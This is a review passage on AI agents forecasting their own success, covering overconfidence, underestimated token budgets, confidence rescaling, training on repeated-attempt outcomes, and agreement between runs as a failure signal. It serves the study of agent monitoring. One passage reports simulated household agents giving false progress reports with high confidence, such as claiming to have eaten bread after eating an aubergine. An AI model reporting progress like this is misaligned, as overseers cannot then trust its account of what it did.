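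None of the forecasting agents could run code. The researchers wanted to keep them from seeing test results and, for forecasts made before the work began, from relying on a partial solution. An agent that could try its patch in a sandbox might forecast much better, but its forecast would then be based on something close to a rollout.

### Choices based on inflated forecasts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at forecasting, but among the Claude models overconfidence fell steadily as capability increased.

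The researchers then offered the models contracts in sequences of nine. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could solve about half of the tasks in each sequence. The model could see the results of the contracts it had already accepted.

If the chance of success is p, accepting a contract earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars on average. To maximise its average earnings, a model should accept when p is above 50%. A model that can solve half the tasks but forecasts 70% for every one would accept them all and earn nothing on average. With perfect forecasts, it would accept only the tasks it could solve and average 50 cents per contract offered.

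The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts, so overly high forecasts caused most of their losses. Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. Its forecasts had fallen only slightly, but it was cautious enough that this changed many of its decisions. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even after a run of failures.

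In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software faults from SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than the related SWE-bench Pro, and made a new forecast after each tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had found that Claude's forecasts fell. The results may have differed because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to examine a partial record for signs of confusion. The tasks and models also differed, so the cause is uncertain. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting an answer than after their first step, and models trained to reason at length were no better than the others.

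### Underestimating the work that remains

An agent can also underestimate how many tokens a task will take (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). If it has 1,000 tokens left and thinks it needs 800, but actually needs 1,500, it will forecast success and then run out.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this error by recording complete runs and then showing the same model each run up to a certain point. The model had to either give a range for the resources the rest of the run would use or declare the task impossible. The test covered five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, document search, software repair, and a simulated warehouse where the resources were money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, underestimates were more common than overestimates.

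The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the "impossible" verdicts that agents did give were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping the agent at its first such verdict would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 would save the most, 64%, but it also wrongly declared the task impossible in 6.6% of the checks on successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 would save 28% and made this mistake in 2.2% of such checks.

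Training corrected some of these mistakes much more easily than others. After a small model learned from examples of the box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy at judging whether it could still finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training, the cost ranges it predicted contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Wider ranges could contain it more than 90% of the time but were too vague to help much with planning.

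### Embodied agents and rescaled confidence

*EmbodiedMonitor* tested newer models as agents in simulated homes. Its 100 tasks ranged from waving a hand to chores with several goals. Before starting, the agent listed which of the task's requirements it expected to meet and stated its confidence that the list was exactly right. When the agent listed every requirement, as it usually did, this confidence was a forecast of success.

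| Model | AUROC before the task | Calibration error, as stated | Calibration error, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

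These models were much better than the coding agents at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail, but they were still far too confident. Their advantage may be partly due to how much the tasks differed in difficulty, since a model needs little self-knowledge to predict that it will do better at waving than at a chore with several parts.

The last column shows the effect of rescaling each stated confidence q with:

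q′ = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

Logit(q) is the logarithm of q/(1 − q), and σ is its inverse, which turns the result back into a probability. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a stated 90% becomes 52% and a stated 60% becomes 31%. The researchers fitted a and b on four fifths of the tasks, using their known outcomes, and measured the error on the rest, so the improvement holds on tasks that weren't used for fitting.

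Unlike the correction from paired robot trials, this method adjusts each forecast instead of only the average. But because the parameter *a* can't be negative, it never reverses the order of two forecasts from the same curve, so it can't improve discrimination.

The agents remained overconfident even after the task had ended and they could review everything they had done, with a calibration error of 0.09 to 0.35. Some of this came from misjudging the results of their own actions. One agent had to wash its face and eat some bread, but it picked up an aubergine and ate that. It reported progress after each action, with 99% and 96% confidence.

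In another test, the simulator made an agent drop its bread. The agent took its empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor. The agents' confidence in the final outcome tended to rise after false reports of progress as well as true ones.

### Training on the outcomes of repeated attempts

Rescaling changes the number after the agent has stated it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trained an agent to state a better number. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and played ALFWorld, the household text game from Chen and Chen's experiment. With each action, it stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed. In every round of training, it attempted four tasks six times each. As well as a reward for finishing the task, each step earned:

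1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, this reward averages 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. For a task where two of the six attempts succeed, the best confidence to state at the start is therefore 33%. In effect, the agent learns to state the success rate that a set of rollouts would give, without running them again.

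Across four versions of this reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. This 42-point gap accounts for nearly all of the original error, and an agent could have removed it by stating 5.7% at every step.

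Hathidara measured discrimination in several ways to find out whether the agent had learned anything else. The table gives AUROC over the first three steps of an attempt.

| What the forecasts had to tell apart | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful and failed attempts at any task | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Easier and harder tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

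The agent became better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, but not reliably better at recognising which attempts at a given task would fail. The training method partly explains this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes the agent's confidence down at every step, and there is no successful attempt to compare them with. The evidence about single attempts is also limited, because at most 20 tasks had both successes and failures. In a second text game, TextWorld, the trained agent did get better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones in the first three steps, but it showed no such improvement over the whole game.

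Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe its own behaviour can change that behaviour. Here the agent's success rate in ALFWorld stayed at about 20%, so a drop in performance doesn't explain why its forecasts became accurate. In TextWorld, the success rate rose from 15% to 26%.

Most other studies report a single AUROC for all attempts at all tasks, which doesn't separate differences between tasks from differences between attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor for SWE-bench Verified that reached an AUROC of 0.841 using only fixed features of each task, without observing the agent. A high AUROC may therefore show only that a forecaster can spot hard tasks. That is enough for deciding which tasks to give an agent, but not for deciding whether to interrupt an attempt already under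 way.

A forecast can also seem to show self-knowledge when it only reflects the number of steps taken. An attempt still running after 40 steps has often gone wrong, so a forecast that falls with every step can have a high AUROC. In ALFWorld, such a forecast beat the trained agent's confidence when Hathidara compared all steps, but it was no better than chance over the first three. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four other models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number.

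### Agreement between repeated attempts

Developers can also run an agent several times on the same task and check whether the attempts agree, which requires neither stated confidence nor a success judge. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence in agents that searched a set of documents to answer questions. Three models answered 100 questions five times each and rated their confidence after every attempt. Agreement predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence reached only 0.48 to 0.55. Combining the two predicted failure no better than agreement alone.

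*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. The researchers ran three models ten times on each task in ALFWorld, in an online shop, and in a set of everyday apps. On average, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.769, higher than all six existing measures of agreement, which ranged from 0.632 to 0.729. The paper's own measure scored highest, at 0.811.

Their measure compares actions only when different attempts reach the same situation. In one household task, five attempts began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. The first action matched in 20 of the 45 pairs of attempts, so agreement was 0.44. All ten attempts later reached a second countertop and did the same things from there on, so agreement was 1. The overall score averages agreement across situations, giving more weight to those that more attempts reached. The older measures mostly compared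 whole sequences of actions, so a single extra step could make two nearly identical attempts look different.

The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether simple agreement beats stated confidence. The studies used different models and tasks, and stated confidence was unusually weak in the question-answering study. Measuring agreement also requires five or ten attempts, while stated confidence requires only one extra question.

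Both studies tested agreement, which differs from success rate. Nobody seems to have directly compared an agent's stated confidence with its success rate on earlier attempts as forecasts of a new attempt at the same task. Ma and colleagues did count successes, but they used the count as the outcome to be predicted from the other measures.

Agreement between attempts can help in deciding when to rely on an answer. Mehta accepted a model's answer only if three attempts agreed. For three of the four models, this meant accepting answers to 54% to 62% of the questions, and 87% to 88% of the accepted answers were right. If every answer had been accepted, 74% to 82% would have been right. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one percentage point in accuracy.

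Agreement is harder to use for correcting mistakes than for detecting them. Taking the majority answer from three attempts improved accuracy by no more than 2 points. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026), a small model's agreement across reworded prompts separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But trying again when agreement was low didn't change a single outcome, although the method used more than four times as many calls to the model. An agent can predict that an attempt will fail even if it has nothing better to try.

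### Why agreement can be confidently wrong

Suppose an agent gives the same answer every time it is asked a particular question, and 70% of its answers are correct. Ten attempts at each question will agree perfectly, even though 30% of the answers are wrong. Agreement measures how much chance affects the agent's behaviour, so it can't detect an error that every attempt shares.

Attempts by the same agent share the model, the instructions and any gaps in the information. They also tend to go wrong early. Mehta argues that one bad search can commit an agent to the wrong line of enquiry, so that later steps build on the mistake instead of correcting it. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), which examines failures by coding agents, argues that voting assumes the samples are independent, which they are not when each step depends on the path the agent has already taken.

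This problem may be worse for models that behave more consistently. Of the four models that Mehta tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied its actions least, and 61% of its errors were on questions where it did nearly the same thing every time. For Llama 3.1 70B, which varied most, the figure was 25%. Some of these errors were correct answers that the scoring rejected, such as "Pasek and Paul" when the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul". On the hardest questions, such mismatches explained about 30% of the consistent failures.

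On some tasks, attempts also agree with each other whether they succeed or fail. In the online shop, nearly every attempt searches, clicks on a product, selects the options and buys it. An agent that buys the wrong product ten times can therefore look as consistent as one that buys the right product. All the agreement measures were fairly weak on this task, and even the new one averaged only about 0.67.

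Asking different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Before the coding work began, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but that prediction was right in only 13% of those cases. When the models looked for bugs in the finished patches, their predictions agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those.

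*SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can improve qualities of a program other than what it does, provides the clearest case. One agent, built on GPT-4.1, had an overall score of 0.0 in all five runs. It would look perfectly reliable if measured only by agreement between runs. Counting its successes would have revealed the failure, but that requires a success judge, which measuring agreement does not.
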